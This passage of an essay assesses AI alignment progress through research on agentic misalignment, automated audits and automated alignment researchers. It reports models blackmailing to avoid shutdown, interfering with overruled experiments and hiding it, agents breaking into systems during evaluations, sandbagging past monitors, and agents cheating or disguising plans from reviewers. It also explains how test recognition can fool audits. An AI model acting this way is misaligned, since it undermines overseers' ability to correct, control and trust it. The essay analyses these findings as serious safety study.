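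However, a misaligned model could do lasting damage without being able to overpower anyone. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones. A model that undermined this work could pass its flaws on to a more capable successor, and people might not notice until several generations later. Smooth progress would not prevent that, so the first premise helps only if the second is also true.

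The best-documented fix is for what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, which includes the blackmail scenario that Thorstad discusses. The Claude 4 models sometimes did something harmful when a fictional dilemma gave them a reason to. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the rest of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations.

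They concluded that the third explanation was mostly right. Nearly all the safety training was on ordinary conversations in which the model used no tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AIs that turn against people. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

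Kutasov and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved in three sorts of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
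| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good behaviour barely helped, even though the scenarios closely resembled the test. Examples that included good reasons helped much more. The advice conversations worked as well as 28 times as much of the other material, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. In the last step of preparing these conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

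A different method trained the model on documents about those principles and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In another set of experiments, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers made progress without a formal definition of misalignment. They tested an informal hypothesis about its cause and found a remedy that also worked on scenarios unlike the ones in training. They admit they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, or know whether the methods will keep working as models improve. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

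The same work shows that a good test score can be misleading. Training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in broader audits that the researchers had kept separate. Anthropic used this kind of training for two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail afterwards, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios.

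*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter post about the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on a test in which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. Leike also treats the fall to nearly zero, starting with Sonnet 4.5, as a sign that simple remedies work. The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are weaker evidence for this than the later ones, because those two models had been trained for the test.

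### Using models to audit models

The automated audit is a broader measure than any single test, and Leike considers it the best available despite its many faults. An AI agent, the auditor, receives a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested could prevent by harming someone. The auditor plays the people and computer systems in the scenario and tries to get the model to misbehave. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it. Anthropic has released an auditing tool called Petri that does this.

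In these audits, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had in May. Opus 4.5 did better again in November. Leike adds that OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. He says other tests and users' impressions match this trend. But most of the evidence comes from a company auditing its own products with its own models.

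An audit can cover only the kinds of scenario somebody thought of, and the judge can miss things. Developers also use the results to decide what to change in training, so the score becomes a target and is subject to Goodhart's law. But an audit is harder to pass by accident than a fixed test, because the auditor invents new details each time.

A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of an audit's scenarios if it took them all for real, but it recognises nine out of ten as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The audit will show a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the next model recognises 99 out of 100, the rate will fall to 0.1 per cent, even if the new model behaves no better than the first outside tests.

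Anthropic has some evidence that Opus 4.5's better behaviour in tests was not mainly due to the model recognising them. Its researchers found a set of training data that made the model much more likely to suspect a test, and removed it. The final model suspected tests less often and misbehaved less. If suspicion had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, removing the data should have revealed it. The team also examined the network's internals to estimate the effect. Leike's best guess is that test recognition matters, but much less than the real improvement. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

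Researchers can test the auditors too, by having them audit models with known faults. Anthropic has published a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours for this purpose. Its researchers also trained models to sabotage the company openly, and found that its pre-release audits could catch them. A model that hides its sabotage well would be a harder test, and researchers can only implant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

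### The failures of summer 2026

Audits continued to find new problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in simulations of serious work. In one, an AI agent was helping with a research project at an AI company, and the people in charge had overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models.

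Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other eleven models hid their interference only once in 220 runs. But each of them interfered openly in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs, blocking or changing the experiment without permission but telling the team. Opus 4.5, which had a perfect record on blackmail, did so in 8.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, because they searched for scenarios that produce failures and adjusted this one using a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. Twenty runs are also too few to show that a model is safe, since a model that never hid its interference in 20 runs could still do so up to 16 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12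 and in 4 of the other 8, so there is no clear sign that suspecting a test made a difference.

Measurement also can't settle whether the open interference counts as a failure. An employee who stops an experiment for ethical reasons and immediately tells everyone may deserve praise, but an AI that does this has overridden the people responsible for it, which a corrigible system would not do. Somebody has to decide whether this is a failure before an auditor can count failures, and that decision requires a clear concept, though not necessarily a formal one.

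Some failures in 2026 affected real systems. In July, several hundred OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked another company's systems. METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after the other company made it public. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations that went back to April.

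In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

The shelving of Astra supports the second premise, since OpenAI found the fault before the public could use the model. The break-ins weaken it, even though the failures were eventually discovered and the developers could respond. One developer learned of the problem after its victim did, and another took up to three months to disclose it. These agents also made little effort to stay hidden for long. The improvement Leike measured in 2025 did not prevent serious misbehaviour once more capable agents had more freedom to act.

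### Whether present models are the easy case

Leike himself says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. They rely on this when they write training examples, read transcripts and check whether a test measures what they think it does. Once models do things nobody understands, improving them would be like raising the score on a test you can't look at and don't fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

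Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's alignment methods, develops the same worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks present models are pretty well aligned and developers can train away faults they can easily detect. But the misaligned behaviour they have found so far was easy to detect. Models often wrote down their bad reasons, and researchers could reproduce the behaviour with made-up scenarios. Blackmail to avoid shutdown resembles the melodramatic AI of fiction. A more capable model could instead imitate what it thinks a real superintelligence would do, which might include hiding its intentions.

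In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three causes of misalignment would turn out to be a catastrophic problem:

| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, on a large enough scale | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that accidentally favours a misaligned character the model learned from text | 10–15% |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% |

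He has since lowered the first estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent, because larger models trained only to predict text have not become agents with their own goals. Developers have seen mild forms of the second problem. In 2025, he thought they had hardly seen the third, because they did little training of that kind.

The third problem could arise when developers reward a model for running a business profitably over many months. Such training also rewards the model for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation. With enough of this training, the model might develop long-term goals. It would then have a reason to behave well in training, so that nobody changed those goals. Rewarding good results would no longer correct its goals, because it would produce good results whatever they were.

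Hubinger thinks developers will then need a training process they can trust even though they can't check the result. They would have to predict from a model's training how it will behave in new situations. Theorists want much the same ability, but Hubinger expects it to come largely from experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. He also hopes that reading a network's internal activity will remain useful, since a model may get better at behaving well in tests while still thinking about the tests.

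In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that more capable models have been better aligned, but thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, for a total of 100 harmful actions a day. If its successor is ten times as reliable but takes 100 million actions a day, 1,000 will be harmful, and some of them may involve more important systems. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell thinks companies would have to make AI millions of times safer to match the risks that people accept from nuclear reactors. By comparison, the fix for agentic misalignment reduced its measured rate by a factor of about 20.

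Barak is more optimistic about oversight. He thinks AI has arguably already passed the point where human supervision alone could keep it safe, but alignment has kept improving. He thinks this is partly because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others. If he is right, the hard case has partly begun and is going fairly well. But he adds that if models did start to scheme, people would have trouble even measuring their alignment, because the models already know a lot about their own circumstances.

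Optimists hope to get through the hard case by having each aligned model help to supervise the next, slightly more capable one. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of aligning the next and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that 20 in a row succeed is only about 82 per cent. People can improve those odds considerably if they notice failures and go back to repair them, but that again depends on the second premise.

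### Automating the measurable part

Leike's fourth premise would make the chain much shorter. He argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an AI as good at the research as they are can do it too, and much faster. People could also read and judge its work, because alignment research is their own field.

Carlsmith makes a similar case in an essay on automating alignment research. He calls an AI that could do this research an "alignment MVP", borrowing the business term "minimum viable product" from an earlier piece by Leike. He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence unaided. It might even be the only way to succeed, if people can build a trustworthy AI researcher but aren't clever enough to align a superintelligence themselves. The plan fails in principle if no amount of human-level research is enough to solve alignment.

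By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code for Leike's team, running audits, and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. The tools are therefore very useful, but far from replacing the team.

Anthropic has since run two larger studies of what it calls automated alignment researchers. The first, in April 2026, used a stand-in for the problem of supervising superhuman AI, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. The study measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80 per cent if it learned from perfect answers. If the strong model reaches 75 per cent by learning from the weak one, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75.

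Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two people spent seven days improving existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then scored 0.97 after five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. However, the models they trained were very small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains disappeared in production. Calculating the score also requires correct answers to determine how well the strong model could have done, and people won't have those answers in the case that matters most.

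The second study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and cheating. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results:

1. An agent reads earlier research and its colleagues' results, then writes a short paper proposing a training method.
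2. A monitor checks the code. It rejects methods that use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five tests of the failure, and rejects it if the model has become much less capable.
5. The agent posts the score and starts again.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. If a model starts at 0.4 on a test where 1 is perfect and the method raises it to 0.7, the method has closed half of the gap. The researchers combine the test scores with a geometric mean, so neglecting any one test lowers the overall score sharply. A method that closes 50, 50 and 2 per cent of the gap on three tests scores 17 per cent overall, whereas the ordinary average would be 34.

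For all ten failures, the best method also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models. It also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the Petri audits. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This suggests that several different tests are much harder to pass than one without a real change in behaviour, at least for small models and familiar failures.

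Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours of work on average. For deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for people, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

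Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude's figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods all really closed 20 per cent of the gap, and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would still appear to close about 33 per cent. The unseen test and the audits are better evidence, since luck on the first set of tests wouldn't improve those results.

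The check on capabilities was weak. A method failed only if it lowered a score by more than about 11 to 13 points. Models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating.

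In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model's alignment score in Petri audits reached 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full process. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing Leike's plan, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that measured its success. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

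### Research that only judgement can check

Both studies gave Claude a number to improve. Anthropic concluded from the first that designing good tests is replacing having ideas and running experiments as the main bottleneck. Some important tasks, called *fuzzy tasks*, have no good test. Leike says his team spent much of 2025 trying to improve models on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that careful reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which they have reliable answers.

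He doesn't think this has to hold up automation. Researchers can already measure several important kinds of progress, and in other areas they could write a detailed marking scheme and keep improving it. AI researchers with poor taste could try far more ideas than a person would, discard the dull results and repeat the interesting experiments many times. Decisions that need taste take up only a small part of his team's time, but they may matter more than that suggests, since a few minutes spent choosing the wrong question can waste a year of good experiments.

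Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. They can check some work by experiment, such as a claim that a new training method makes models cheat less, and other work by formal methods, such as having a mathematician or a computer go through a proof. For the rest, which he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His examples include identifying new threats, judging an overall safety case, and stating the concepts of alignment more formally. He notes that people have a good record of judging science and mathematics but a weak one in philosophy and in predicting the future, where disagreements can last indefinitely.

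He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher will mostly take experimental work. That researcher could then help with conceptual questions by running huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, how models generalise, and ways to detect deception. He still expects that conceptual research will be needed before anyone can build a safe superintelligence.

A further difficulty, raised in a reader's comment below *Alignment is not solved*, is that copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, whereas science corrects itself partly because different groups make different ones. If three independent reviewers each miss a subtle flaw 20 per cent of the time, all three miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. With copies of one model, the chance that all of them miss it could stay close to 20 per cent however many copies there are. The reader adds that all research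 involves fuzzy judgements, including how to write the code and what to plot, so nobody can check them separately from the rest of the work.

Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that for flattery, 98 per cent of Claude's methods belonged to one family, and for power seeking, 95 per cent used a different single approach. This did no visible harm, because the tests showed which methods worked. On a question without a test, the same uniformity could be mistaken for consensus. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, although these are trained on much of the same text.

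If AIs do the research, dishonesty would be harder to deal with than mistakes. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that models could deliberately do worse at machine learning experiments without simple AI monitors detecting it. Even if the AI is honest, people can check a flaw it points out much more easily than its claim that there are no others.

### Whether the handover brings back definitions

The fourth premise conflicts with Soares and Fallenstein's warning against delegating a crucial task before anyone understands exactly what it is. Hubinger similarly argues that if people don't work on the hard parts themselves, they won't know what they are building the automated researcher for or be able to tell how well it is doing.

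Automated researchers could also find the definitions. A thousand copies of a model working at human speed would do about twice as much work in a month as MIRI is estimated to have done on agent foundations in a decade. People can also partly check definitions by looking for counterexamples. Once somebody had thought of the agent that presses its own shutdown button after an unlucky coin toss, anyone could see that the definition behind it was wrong. Automated researchers could propose definitions and search for such counterexamples far faster than people have, and a computer could check their proofs.

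A definition might still be wrong after a search for flaws, particularly if the model that wrote it also did the searching. For this reason, Carlsmith counts formalising concepts as conceptual research. People would need concepts clear enough to recognise a bad definition, but they wouldn't have to produce the mathematics themselves or have it ready before the handover. This weakens the claim that human theorists must find the definitions first, though someone may still need them eventually.

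Another problem is that people would have to decide whether to trust the AI researcher before it had found the definitions. Leike would rely on auditing the AI and reading its work, which he thinks people can do when the AI is about as capable as they are. Hubinger also supports the plan, but points out that aligning the researcher might require solving some of the hard problems first. He expects automation to be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arrive.

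Time may also run short. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only in work that lasts for days, which would make alignment experiments slow, while developers get quicker feedback on capabilities. Barak doubts that AI can simply take over alignment research from here. He expects alignment to need many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and large groups of agents, rather than one clever idea. AI can help with these experiments, he says, but people shouldn't wait for it to solve the problem, because companies will keep using it for increasingly important work in the meantime.
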